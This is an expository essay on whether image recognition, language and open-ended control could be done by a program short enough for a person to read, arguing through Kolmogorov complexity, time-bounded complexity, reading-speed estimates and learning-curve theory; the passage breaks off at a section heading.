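# Whether vision, language and open-ended control can be done by a program short enough to read

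## Description length and the argument built on it

Most AI systems that recognise images, hold conversations or act in unfamiliar surroundings are neural networks. A neural network is a fixed arrangement of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network produces the right outputs. Anyone who has the weights can print them, but reading them gives almost no idea why a given input produces a given output. One proposed remedy is to replace the network with an ordinary program, written by people or by another AI system, that a person could read and check before relying on it.

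Some researchers doubt that any such program could be short enough to read. Seeing, using language and acting in open-ended settings may each involve so many separate facts and exceptions that a correct program would take billions of bits, however cleverly its author organised it. On this view, a network is opaque because its task is large, and replacing it with code would only produce another unreadable file. Other researchers expect that short programs exist, though they may take far too long to run or nobody may have found them yet. A third group accepts that the programs are long but thinks people could still read them in parts.

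All three camps are arguing about length, so they need a measure that does not depend on coding style. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each developed one in the 1960s, and their work grew into the field of algorithmic information theory.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The description length of a program is the number of bits needed to write it down, including its constants and stored tables. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops, with no limit on how long the program runs. In an online primer, Kun compares two strings of fifty binary digits. One alternates between 1 and 0, so a tiny program can print it by repeating a two-digit block twenty-five times. The other has no visible pattern, and the shortest program that prints it is probably not much shorter than one that contains the whole string.

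Most strings are like the second one, which can be proved by counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 programs shorter than n bits, so at least one n-bit string has no program shorter than itself. The same count shows that fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. It doesn't settle whether any particular string, or any particular task, is one of the exceptions. No general procedure computes K. A short program for x is enough to show that K(x) is small, but showing that K(x) is large is much harder, and Chaitin proved a severe limit on when it can be done.

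Conditional complexity, K(y | x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x as input. In Kun's example, the number 50 is nearly all the information needed to produce the alternating string, but it hardly helps with the patternless one.

Seeing is closer to a function, a rule that assigns an output to every possible input, than to a string. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) extends the definition to functions by measuring the shortest program that returns the right output for each input. The difference matters for yes-or-no tasks. If a program is given a single photograph that doesn't count toward its length, the answer "cat" takes about one bit, because the program can contain the answer. The task can require a long program only because one program has to handle every photograph.

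### Why the choice of language matters

"Shortest program" is incomplete until someone names the programming language. The standard reply is the invariance theorem, by which the choice changes K by no more than a fixed amount. Shalizi's notes, *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015), write the amount out. For any two general-purpose languages, say Python and Lisp:

K(x in Python) ≤ K(x in Lisp) + the length of a Lisp interpreter written in Python

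To prove this, we put the interpreter in front of the shortest Lisp program for x, which gives a Python program for x. The shortest Python program for x can be no longer than this one. The interpreter's length doesn't depend on x, so it becomes negligible as the strings under study grow, and theorists usually ignore it.

For a single fixed task, the constant in the invariance theorem can't be ignored. A language could have a built-in command called is_cat, which takes a photograph and correctly reports whether there is a cat in it. In that language, cat recognition is one line long. The theorem still holds, because an interpreter for the language, written in Python, has to contain the implementation of is_cat. If that takes a billion bits, the constant is a billion bits, and the length has moved from the program into the language. Any task can be made one line long this way, so the claim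 that vision has a short program is uninformative unless it specifies the language.

For a reader, then, a program's length has to be counted from primitives the reader already understands, such as arithmetic, comparisons, loops and lookups in a table that the program prints in full. A library counts at its full length unless the reader already knows how it works, and a neural network that a program calls by name counts with all its weights. The function is_cat does not qualify as a primitive even though every reader knows what a cat is, because people can recognize a cat without knowing the rule their visual system uses to get from patches of light to "cat". A reader who lacks that rule can test is_cat on pictures but cannot check it by reading.

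### Length and running time

K places no limit on running time, which is a serious omission for anyone who wants to use the program. The time-bounded version, Kᵗ, adds a limit. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (Lu and Oliveira, 2022) defines Kᵗ(x) as the length of the shortest program that outputs x in at most t steps, where t is fixed beforehand and may depend on the length of x. In the conditional form, Kᵗ(y | x), the program again receives x as input, and x does not count toward its length. The paper also gives a measure due to Leonid Levin, Kt, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program.

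Prime numbers show why counting running time matters. When Lu and Oliveira wrote, the fastest known method for producing an n-bit prime without random guessing took roughly 2 to the power n/2 steps. The program is very short, since it consists of a fixed method plus the number n, so the prime it prints has a tiny K. But the upper bound it gives on Kt is about n/2, nearly all of it from running time.

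*Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) describes time-bounded complexity as a function that falls as the time limit rises, and credits Charles Bennett with pointing out in the 1970s that it can be large even when K is small. It also depends on the machine in a way that K does not. Under Lu and Oliveira's definitions, moving to a well-chosen universal machine adds a constant to the length and also multiplies the running time by a factor that grows with the logarithm of t. In practical terms, *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains time-bounded complexity as the best compression available when decompression has to finish by a deadline.

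Chess is the classic example. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) described a perfect player in a single paragraph. It lists every legal move, every reply, and so on until each line of play ends, and marks the final positions as wins, draws or losses. Then it works backwards, giving each earlier position the best result that the side to move can force. Apart from the rules of chess, this is a complete program, and most people could follow it, but it is useless in practice because it would take far too long to run. With about 30 legal moves per turn, one move by each side gives about a thousand possibilities, and a forty-move game gives about 10¹²⁰ lines of play. Shannon wrote that a machine checking one line every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years for its first move (his figures give about 10¹⁰⁶).

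Shannon also described the opposite design, a "dictionary" that lists the right move for every possible position. It would give a move at once, but it would need about 10⁴³ entries. The two designs can play identical chess. If a simple rule chooses between equally good moves, the short search program could in principle print the whole dictionary, so the dictionary's Kolmogorov complexity is also small.

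Real chess programs fall between these extremes, well short of perfect play. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reports a network of 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without looking ahead, with a blitz rating of 2895 on the website Lichess. At 16 bits a weight, that is about 4.3 billion bits. Chessdom's *Tiniest of engines produce a 3000 ELO+ show at TCEC 4k* covers a competition for programs of at most 4,096 bytes, or about 33,000 bits. The entrants play above grandmaster level, and the best two have ratings over 3000. The ratings come from different pools, so they aren't comparable point for point, but the network is about 130,000 times as long as the small programs. The small programs compensate by searching through possible moves during the game.

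The smallest version of kz04px's *4ku*, one of the top two entrants, is a compressed source file with a launch script that compiles the source on the host computer. The 4,096 bytes therefore don't include the C++ compiler, which is the is_cat problem again on a small and fairly harmless scale. Chess also shows that a network's size is poor evidence of how long a program its task requires. But chess has short rules because people invented it, and the camps dispute whether anything comparable holds for photographs or conversation.

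Stephen Wolfram's "computational irreducibility" is a different idea that often comes up in the same discussions. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram applies the term to systems whose outcome one can effectively find only by tracing every step. An idealised planet is reducible, since a formula gives its position at any date. Wolfram's irreducible examples are mostly cellular automata, which are grids of coloured cells that a fixed rule updates repeatedly. The rules are very short, but Wolfram stresses that they can generate patterns in which standard methods of analysis detect no regularity. Wolfram's note *Algorithmic information theory* explains that data from a simple program can never be algorithmically random, which is Kolmogorov's sense of the word, because the program is a short description of the data.

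Irreducibility is therefore about running time, not program length. A cellular automaton can have a one-line description but no shortcut to its thousandth step, while a table of a billion random bits has no short description, but any entry can be found with a single lookup. Wolfram argues in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024) that training tends to pick up irreducible processes that happen to work, so a network has no overall "human-level" explanation, only "pockets" of reducibility where simpler laws apply. If he is right, someone could read all of a one-page program and still be unable to predict what it will do, but that doesn't imply that the program would have to be longer.

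### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the case against readable programs takes four steps.

1. The task has a large description length. The shortest program that does it within the accepted tolerance (the share of cases it may get wrong) is L bits long, and L is very large.
2. Every faithful program for the task, meaning one that gives the right outputs up to that same error rate, is at least L bits long.
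3. In the time available a person can read only B bits, and B is much smaller than L.
4. So no faithful program for the task is readable.

Step 2 follows from the word "shortest", and it applies to explanations as well as programs. If a reader could work out a system's outputs from a written explanation, that explanation is effectively a program, so it cannot be shorter than the minimum either. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves a version of this for trained models, showing that an explanation with zero error cannot be simpler than the model, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity. But the theorem concerns a given model, and a network may contain much that its task does not require. A replacement program has to match only the task, so it can omit the rest.

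Zero error is a stricter standard than most people would set. A recogniser that may miss one cat in twenty could be far shorter than one that may miss one in a million, and step 1 has to hold at whatever error rate users would accept. Step 1 also depends on whether L limits running time. If it doesn't, perfect chess is a counterexample to any general rule that hard tasks have long programs. A time limit makes step 1 easier to believe, but it narrows the conclusion to the claim that no faithful program that finishes in useful time is readable. That would still rule out a readable program for most practical purposes.

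People who expect short programs reject step 1, at least for K. Those who think the short programs take too long to run can still accept it for time-bounded complexity. Those who think short, reasonably fast programs exist but haven't been found reject it for both.

People who think a long program can be understood through its parts can accept the first three steps and still reject the fourth, which goes from "too long to read" to "unreadable". Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, take that step as a premise of their impossibility theorem, holding that an excessively long explanation is not interpretable whatever its content. They consider the objection that a long text might be easy to understand if it is regular, and their answer is sound for repetitive text. The digits 01 repeated a million times are easy to grasp, but a one-line program prints them, so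 their description length is short. The answer doesn't cover a program whose thousand modules are all different and each simple to use.

The argument depends on what "readable" means. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton separates two meanings that are still in use, for instance in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026). A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole of it at once and work through the calculation from input to output in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each part has its own intuitive explanation. Step 4 is hard to reject if "readable" means simulatable, but open to challenge if it means decomposable. Lipton adds that simulatability may itself have two meanings, one based on the model's size and the other on the work needed to run it, since a large model can take little work to run. A balanced decision tree with a million endpoints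 is far too big to hold in mind, but any single decision passes through only about twenty questions, which a patient reader could follow by hand.

### How much a person can read

Step 3 is the only step that can be quantified. Suzuki and Wang do this in an appendix, using an average reading speed of 238 words a minute for English non-fiction and 4.6 characters a word. That makes about 1,095 characters a minute, or 575 million in a year of nonstop reading. Their total of about 4 billion bits a year follows if each character counts as 7 bits, as in basic ASCII. They compare this with a network of 7 billion weights, which is "extremely small" by the standards of 2026. At 4 bits a weight, the network comes to 28 billion bits, which would take seven years of nonstop reading.

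At a more realistic 2,000 hours a year, a reader has 120,000 minutes, enough for about 131 million characters, or 0.92 billion bits at the same rate. Reading the small network would then take thirty years, which is most of a career. That is discouraging but possible, so step 3 depends on a judgement about how much of a reader's life a program is worth.

Seven bits a character is generous. English is so predictable that a letter carries only about 1.0 to 1.5 bits of information, according to *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits*, which uses 1.3 as a working value. Zheng and Meister likewise warn in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that counting the keys on a keyboard hugely overestimates the information in typed text. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites their work for a direct estimate of reading speed, 28 to 45 bits a second, above which comprehension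 suffers. The table recalculates the budget under each assumption.

| Way of counting | Bits read in a 2,000-hour year | Working years for 28 billion bits |
|---|---|---|
| 7 bits a character | 0.92 billion | 30 |
| 45 bits a second | 0.32 billion | 86 |
| 28 bits a second | 0.20 billion | 139 |
| 1.3 bits a character | 0.17 billion | 164 |

The estimates suggest that one reader covers between 0.2 and 0.9 billion bits in a working year. They differ by a factor of about five, which is close agreement for figures of this kind. Someone who read code as fast as non-fiction would cover 131 million characters, or about 3.3 million lines at 40 characters a line. Very few people can read code that fast, so the true figure for code is smaller.

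If the test is whether a person can hold the whole program in mind, the budget is much smaller. Suzuki and Wang cite the record for memorising pi as 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits. The small network is about 120,000 times that size.

The network's size is an upper limit on the shortest program that behaves as the network does. The shortest may be far smaller, as the tiny chess programs are far smaller than the chess network, so none of this shows that vision or language needs 28 billion bits. The budget does give a threshold for how long a readable program can be. If the shortest adequate program for a task took 10 million bits, a reader could read a plainly written version in about three weeks, even at the slowest rate in the table. At 10 billion bits, the same reader would need almost sixty years.

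The words "plainly written" matter because the shortest program for any task would be very hard to read. Any pattern left in it could be used to shorten it further, so the shortest program looks like a series of coin tosses. The small version of 4ku is a mild, real example. Its source is "stripped, minified, compressed" to fit the size limit, and a person can't usefully read it until a machine unpacks it. Readable code uses extra bits for descriptive names, comments, spacing and some repetition. English prose is redundant too. It carries 1.3 bits a letter out of a possible 4.7, so almost three-quarters of its capacity is redundancy.

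The last row of the table already allows for this. If readable code is about as redundant as English, a program whose shortest form is a billion bits would fill some 770 million characters and take nearly six working years to read. (Applying the low rate to text already lengthened for readability would count the same redundancy twice.) A lower limit on the length of the shortest program is therefore also a lower limit for every readable one, and a readable program would be much longer. But finding a very short program for vision would not guarantee a short readable one, because it would still have to be expanded into something a person can follow. Lipton's caution that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network applies to the expanded program.

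## The case that vision, language and open-ended control have no short program

People suspected that seeing has no short description before there was a mathematics of description length. In his September 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, John von Neumann discussed Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's theorem that a finite network of idealised neurons can carry out any behaviour that can be described completely and unambiguously in words. The theorem countered the view that no mechanism could do what a brain does, but it left open how long the description would have to be.

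Von Neumann used the example of triangles. It is easy to describe how an organism might recognise two straight-sided triangles as the same kind of shape, but people also recognise triangles that have curved sides, have gaps in their sides, or are only a patch of shading. Each addition lengthens the description, and triangles are a tiny part of "visual analogy", his name for the general ability to see that things are alike. He did not know whether a full definition of this ability would take thousands of volumes, millions, or some altogether impractical number. He suggested that the simplest definition might be the wiring of the visual brain itself, which would then, like a patternless string, have no description shorter than itself.

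He had no proof of this and didn't claim one. In the discussion afterwards, a Dr Gerard asked whether there was a catch in the words "anything that could be put into verbal form". Von Neumann replied that the real difficulty was doing it in a number of words that "can be read in a lifetime", which is very nearly step 3 of the argument. He was more hopeful in his next remark, saying it was quite likely that someone could describe all the outwardly visible functions of the nervous system in ten or twenty years. But he expected a network built from that description to be far larger than a brain, and perhaps too large for the universe. That sounds more like Shannon's perfect chess player, which is easy to describe and impossible to run, than like a string of coin tosses. People who think vision has no short program can find support in the lecture, and so can people who think it has one that is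 impractical to run.

### Problems that are their own simplest description

Marr (1977, *Artificial Intelligence*), who worked on vision at MIT, turned the idea into a distinction between two types of theory. A problem has a Type 1 theory if someone can state what a system has to compute, and why, separately from any method of computing it. The Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies, has one. Its mathematics is short and settled, and several algorithms carry it out. Other problems have only a Type 2 theory, because many processes solve them by acting at once and their interaction "is its own simplest description". Marr regarded the two types as the ends of a spectrum.

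Marr's leading candidate for Type 2 was protein folding. Many forces act on the chain as it folds, and only a few matter at any moment, but those few are decisive, so a theory that leaves any out will fail. But this doesn't show that a Type 2 problem needs a long program. Marr noted that the most promising work on folding used brute force, running a detailed model of the chain and its surroundings until the shape settled. The physics in such a model is fairly compact, and the model is demanding mainly because it takes a long time to run.

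Marr's visual example is better evidence that the program would be long. To separate a figure from its background, a visual system needs many facts about images, which derive from how matter holds together. He saw no reason for them all to follow from one theory. Researchers would have to sort them out one by one, and each addition would let the system handle more complex images. Marr had seen something similar happen with texture. Béla Julesz had proposed a short rule that people can tell two textures apart only if certain simple statistics of the patterns differ. The rule was often right, but Julesz then found textures that differ in those statistics and still look the same. To try to cover what the rule missed, Marr replaced it with a longer theory, a collection of grouping processes with messy details and some apparently arbitrary preferences, such as one for vertical and horizontal arrangements.

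Marr suspected that English grammar might also be Type 2, with no deep principle behind its conventions for fitting thoughts into a sequence of words.

### Language and the outside world

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira contrasted the short equations of physics with a grammar of English that runs to more than 1,700 pages and is still informal and incomplete. In a notice on Google's research site, Pereira (2009) urged the field to "embrace complexity" and give up on extremely elegant theories.

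A person could still read a grammar of that size. At 3,000 characters a page, it has about 5 million characters, which would take two working weeks to read at the speed Suzuki and Wang assume. Most of the program's length therefore has to come from elsewhere, and Halevy and colleagues suggested memorised phrases. The best translation systems of the time consisted mostly of huge tables of them, and their builders added a general rule only where it beat memorisation, as with dates and numbers. Discarding rare items to save space was almost always a mistake, because much of the data consisted of "individually rare but collectively frequent events".

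The size of those tables is a loose upper limit on how long a translation program has to be. Neural networks have since replaced them and translate better, partly because a network can use one regularity where a table needs thousands of separate entries. The part of the 2009 argument that still holds is that English has hundreds of thousands of words, and people coin new ones and change the use of old ones every day.

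In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton extended the claim to all the contents of minds, which he called "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He argued that ideas about space, objects and other agents are part of an arbitrary outside world whose complexity is endless, so researchers should build in only the methods a system needs to discover them. His evidence is the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where programs that relied on search, learning and more computation outperformed programs that relied on their authors' knowledge of the subject.

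This history is good evidence about how to build AI systems but weaker evidence about program length. Sutton describes the chess approach that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 as simpler than its rivals. It won by searching more, which supports the view that hard tasks have short programs that take a long time to run. Speech and vision fit his conclusion better, since the winning systems used large amounts of data.

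A more recent interview with Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, introduces their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. If that is right, even a readable program for open-ended control that was adequate when someone checked it would gradually become inadequate, and its updates would need checking too.

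### Where the bits come from

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, give the fullest version of the argument. They start by noting that the code to define and train an image-recognition network takes fewer than 100 lines, which students learn to understand, but the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog. They think that understanding, at least for now, requires a compact description, so they ask which tasks have one.

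Tic-tac-toe can be played by a short program. There are 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules in order of importance never loses. Go seems to have no short program. People have long tried to distil the game into instruction books, largely without success, and nobody knows a compact way to judge a position at a glance. Lillicrap and Kording call the rules of good Go play "heavy tailed", meaning that after a player has learned a small number of them, learning the rest would still improve their play a great deal.

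Lillicrap and Kording also cite the number of possible games of Go, which exceeds 10 to the power 10⁴⁸. This adds little, because Shannon's exhaustive search would play perfect Go as well as perfect chess. A *fast* judgement of a Go position appears to have no short description, and they limit their claim to "instantaneous valuation". Go may therefore have high time-bounded complexity, but its Kolmogorov complexity is small.

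The argument also applies outside games. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. People aren't born knowing these facts and couldn't work them out from general principles, and they know similar facts about thousands of other kinds of object. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that most of the information in a working model comes from the world, which is complicated and arguably can't be compressed. On this account, a network is large because it has stored many facts that have no common explanation.

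Given the training data and the random numbers used in training, a short program can reproduce every weight in a network, so the network's conditional complexity is small. Without the data, a program has to contain whatever the network learned from them. Lillicrap and Kording therefore suggest dividing any account of a brain or a network into a compact part, which covers the architecture, learning rule and objective, and a part that can't be compacted, which covers what the system learned. For people, they put an upper limit on the compact part of 6 billion bits, the size of the human genome, most of which is redundant or unrelated to the brain.

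Neuroscientists sometimes reply that a gas also has too many atoms to list, yet temperature and pressure summarise it very well. Lillicrap and Kording answer that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique, with a memory that goes back to the animal's birth. A summary might still usefully predict some things, such as eye movements, but they doubt it could do the brain's work in a complicated environment.

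To gauge the size of the second part, they cite an estimate that people know roughly 30,000 categories of object, and suggest that people know possibly megabytes about each and "certainly more than a few bytes". That range is too wide to settle whether the second part is short enough to read. At 10 bytes a category, the total is 2.4 million bits, which a person could read in under a week even at the slowest rate in the earlier table. At a megabyte a category, it is 240 billion bits, or more than 250 years of work at the fastest rate. The argument needs a figure near the top of the range, and the balloon example doesn't show that the figure is that high.

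For language alone the figure is much smaller. Lillicrap and Kording cite work by Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi, who estimated that a person stores about 1.5 megabytes when learning a language. That is 12 million bits, or about three and a half weeks of reading. The estimate covers knowledge of the language but not of everything people talk about, so it doesn't tell us how long a program that could hold a conversation would be. But it suggests that if no such program is short enough to read, the reason is mostly the subject matter and only slightly the grammar and vocabulary.

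Control varies even more. Lillicrap and Kording mention the reflex that keeps the eyes steady while the head turns. Scientists have good simple models of this reflex because the relevant part of the world is simple. An agent that must handle any household or road needs facts about balloons and much else, so its program should be at least long enough to hold those facts. The argument from arbitrary facts therefore applies to open-ended control but not to narrow tasks.

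Lillicrap and Kording treat their conclusion as provisional. They allow that someone may find an intermediate language in which people could write a powerful image recogniser directly instead of training one. They also have no proof that some trained networks can't be meaningfully understood, and they suggest looking for one.

### What a large model implies

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) use the size of current models to argue against mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a trained network do. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person could keep in mind would fill about a kilobyte, or one paragraph. If such an explanation existed, they write, it "might suggest" that developers could greatly simplify the model and had never needed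 anything so complex.

In support, Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2018 interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton said that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago". Hendrycks and Hiscott add that a compressed account of a model can keep its main features but will lose the edge cases, where the risks often are.

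Part of this argument is sound, since a faithful one-paragraph explanation would amount to a one-paragraph program that could replace the model. But that program might take far too long to run, and developers would then still need the large model. A short, fast program might also exist without anyone having found it. Marr had already warned that failing to find a Type 1 theory "does not mean that it does not exist". His own example of a Type 1 problem, the Fourier transform, illustrates this. Joseph Fourier introduced it in the early nineteenth century, but the fast algorithm for computing it, which takes a few lines of code, became widely known only in 1965.

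Hinton's remark still has some force. Many capable people spent decades trying to write rules for recognising objects, with poor results, which makes it less likely that a page or two of rules would be enough. The remark is much weaker evidence against longer programs. A program of 10 million bits would run to nearly 200,000 lines in readable form, and researchers were unlikely to find all of its contents by thinking about pedestrians. The terabytes that models occupy are at least a billion times the kilobyte that Hendrycks and Hiscott consider. Most programs that a person could read over months or years fall between those sizes, and the essay gives no separate reason to exclude them.

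### How much the rare cases cost

Edge cases are the part of this view that is easiest to put into numbers. Suppose that a task consists of separate facts, that each case depends on exactly one of them, and that the k-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.5. A program that stores the n most common facts gets every other case wrong. The frequencies have to add up to 1, so each is k^−1.5 divided by 2.612, the sum of the whole series. Adding up everything after the n-th fact gives

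share of cases uncovered ≈ 2 / (2.612 × √n) ≈ 0.77 / √n

The program needs a hundred times as many facts to cut the share of cases it misses by a factor of ten. It misses about 7.7% of cases with 100 facts, 0.77% with 10,000, and 0.077% with a million.

For a general exponent 1 + a, the uncovered share falls in proportion to n^−a, so halving it takes 2^(1/a) times as many facts. At an exponent of 1.5, that is 4 times as many. As the exponent approaches 1, the multiplier grows without limit. The table adds two lower exponents, 1.24 and 1.083, which come from attempts to measure the tail in language models.

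| Facts stored | Uncovered, exponent 1.5 | Uncovered, exponent 1.24 | Uncovered, exponent 1.083 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.7% | 29% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 0.77% | 9.6% | 44% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.077% | 3.2% | 30% |
| Multiplier to halve the error | 4 | 18 | about 4,200 |

If a fact takes 100 bits, a million facts take 100 million bits, which is about seven months of reading at the slowest rate. At an exponent of 1.5, a program containing those million facts would fail in about one in 1,300 cases. At 1.083, the same program would fail in almost a third of cases, and reducing that to 7.7% would take some 16 trillion facts. The long-tail argument is therefore rather weak at the first exponent and very strong at the second, but few people who use it state the exponent.

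The calculation also depends on treating the facts as separate. If one rule covers a thousand of them, as the usual rule for forming English plurals covers thousands of nouns, the program needs to store only the rule and its exceptions. The count of facts equals the length of the program (up to a constant) only if no such rules are left to find.

### Evidence from learning curves

A network's error usually falls as a power law as it gets more data or more weights, so each doubling removes about the same fraction of the remaining error. A long tail of facts would produce this pattern, though researchers can't observe the list of facts directly.

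Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed the simplest case, a learner that memorises every labelled item it sees, answers correctly when an item recurs, and fails on anything new. If the frequencies of the items follow a power law with exponent 1 + a, the expected error after n examples falls roughly as n^−b, where b = a/(1 + a). When a = 0.5, b = 1/3, so halving the error takes eight times as many examples. Models with a fixed, finite number of adjustable quantities typically give b = 1/2 or b = 1, while large networks show smaller values. Hutter conjectured that any explanation of the smaller values must assume data of "unbounded complexity", which no finite model can fully explain.

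If correct, the conjecture would be close to a statistical proof of step 1. But Hutter calls his own model "totally unrealistic" as an account of deep learning, and its learner also never looks for a rule. Suppose the items are numbered and the correct label is "yes" for even numbers and "no" for odd ones. A one-line program can do the task, yet the memorising learner produces the same slow curve. The curve depends on how often items recur and how the learner works, and in this case it carries no information about the shortest program.

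A similar caution applies to *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), a theoretical paper on why networks memorise apparently useless labels. It proposes that a learner may need to memorise rare and atypical cases to reach near-best accuracy, because it has too little data to predict them any other way. But someone who already knew the rule behind those cases wouldn't need to store them individually.

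*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) compares Hutter's model, which has no rules, with one in which a hidden grammar generates the data in layers and a network improves as it infers the grammar's rules. The number of examples the network needs is proportional to v × m^L, where v is the number of symbols in each layer, m the number of rules for each symbol and L the number of layers. A grammar with ten symbols, ten rules for each and four layers has only 400 rules, but a network would need on the order of 100,000 examples to learn it. Slow learning is therefore compatible with a short program. But in experiments with image-recognition networks, the learning curve for this kind of grammar was S-shaped, with a fairly sudden improvement, so a smooth power law is some evidence against a single small grammar of this kind.

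*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies the long-tail idea to the size of networks. It assumes that a network learns discrete units of knowledge or skill, called quanta, roughly in order of how often each is useful. If those frequencies follow a power law with exponent 1 + a, the reducible part of the network's prediction error falls as n^−a, where n is the number of quanta learned, as in the long-tail calculation. If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, this part of the error falls as the same power of the network's size.

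They first tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each subtask asked whether a particular set of three bits, out of 100, contained an odd or even number of ones. The networks learned individual subtasks suddenly, while the average loss over all of them fell smoothly as a power law. Specifying which three of the 100 positions a subtask uses takes about 17.3 bits of information, so a table for all 500 subtasks needs under 9,000 bits. The widest network they trained had about 300,000 weights, or nearly 5 million bits at 16 bits a weight. The task did produce a power law from a list of separate facts, but that list was more than 500 times shorter than the network that learned it.

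Michaud and colleagues then studied Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. The reducible error fell with an exponent of 0.083 across the first six models, but the largest model did not fit the trend. If the theory is right, the frequencies of the quanta of language have an exponent of 1.083 (the last column of the table), and halving the error takes about 4,200 times as many quanta. As a separate check, they grouped 10,000 of the smallest model's confident, correct predictions by which weights each one depended on. The sizes of the groups fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, while the theory predicts −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and counted this as rough agreement. But the difference matters a great deal for the length of a program, because halving the error takes about 18 times as many quanta if the slope is −1.24 and about 4,200 times as many if it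 is −1.08.

They acknowledge that most individual predictions improved gradually over several model sizes, so either many quanta contribute to each prediction or learning isn't discrete. The theory also treats quanta as independent, but they suggest that a hierarchy, in which some skills depend on others, might make more sense.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) tested the quantization model and gives some support to that suggestion. It reports that the model accurately predicts how error falls with network size, but usually underestimates how fast error falls with the number of training steps. The model assumes that a skill half as common takes twice as long to learn. In the paper's alternative, the Domino model, completing one skill starts the learning of the next, and the predictions look closer to published results. Both models fail when the frequency exponent is exactly 1, where they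 predict that larger networks do no better. This is a problem because word frequencies in English have an exponent of about 1.

If networks do learn rare skills sooner than frequency alone would allow, they may be reusing parts of what they have already learned. A program could reuse those parts too, which would make it shorter than a count of separate facts implies.

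## The case that short programs exist but run too long or remain unfound

Lillicrap and Kording list facts about balloons, but balloons, children and cameras all obey the same physical laws, and those laws fit on a few pages. If these laws produce every scene a camera can record, perhaps a short program could recognise the scenes. Speakers and agents are physical too, so a short program might also handle language and control. On this view, networks are large because they have to answer quickly, or because training failed to find a shorter program.

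### What physics contributes

There are 256^1,000,000 possible greyscale photographs with a million pixels and 256 levels of brightness. An arbitrary rule for telling cats from dogs would need an entry for each one, yet networks with at most a few million weights can tell them apart well. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) attribute this to the laws of physics, which tend to be local (things act on their neighbours), symmetric (the laws are the same everywhere) and expressible as low-order polynomials.

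These properties can greatly reduce the number of coefficients a model needs. Suppose that the logarithm of an image's probability is a quadratic formula in the brightness of its pixels. If every pair of pixels can interact, the formula has about 500 billion coefficients. If only adjacent pixels interact, it has about 4 million, and if the formula is also the same everywhere in the image, it needs only five. But a formula this simple generates only blurry noise, not pictures of cats. Lin and colleagues get further by assuming that the world produces data in a hierarchy of simple stages, which suits networks with many layers. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis on deep learning, likewise names locality and compositionality (the building of wholes from simpler parts) as its two key principles.

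It is less clear that physics guarantees this structure. *Why and When Can Deep—but Not Shallow—Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (2016) leaves open whether the basic equations imply locality at every scale, and suggests instead that local methods are good enough for the problems that mattered in evolution. In that case, a short program might be enough for spotting predators but not for reading X-rays.

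### Drawing a scene and recognising it

The physics argument is strongest for producing an image of a given category. Lin and colleagues call the reverse step, from the image to its category, "more complicated". By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an image shows a cat is proportional to the probability that a cat would produce that image, multiplied by how common cats are. A program that can draw every category can therefore recognise them in principle, by drawing every possible scene and comparing each one with the image.

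Like Shannon's perfect chess player, this program is short but would take too long to run to be useful. A 1,000-bit description is too small to capture the contents of a kitchen drawer, yet it allows about 10³⁰¹ scenes, far more than there are lines of play in chess.

In general, a function and its inverse have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity, because a function can be inverted by trying every input. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this no longer holds when running time is limited. In an example borrowed from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, a mystery writer can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a reader who predicts the name has to work it out from the clues. A visual system is in the reader's position, and the method it needs may be much longer than the method that produced the scene.

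A simulation would also need more than the laws of physics, because those laws allow planets without cats and don't determine which animals English speakers call cats. The program would have to simulate evolution and human history, or contain data about their outcomes. Finzi and colleagues accept that simulated physics might be a far simpler program for natural data than any network, but they think running it is probably beyond any observer that could physically exist.

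### What a newborn brain contains

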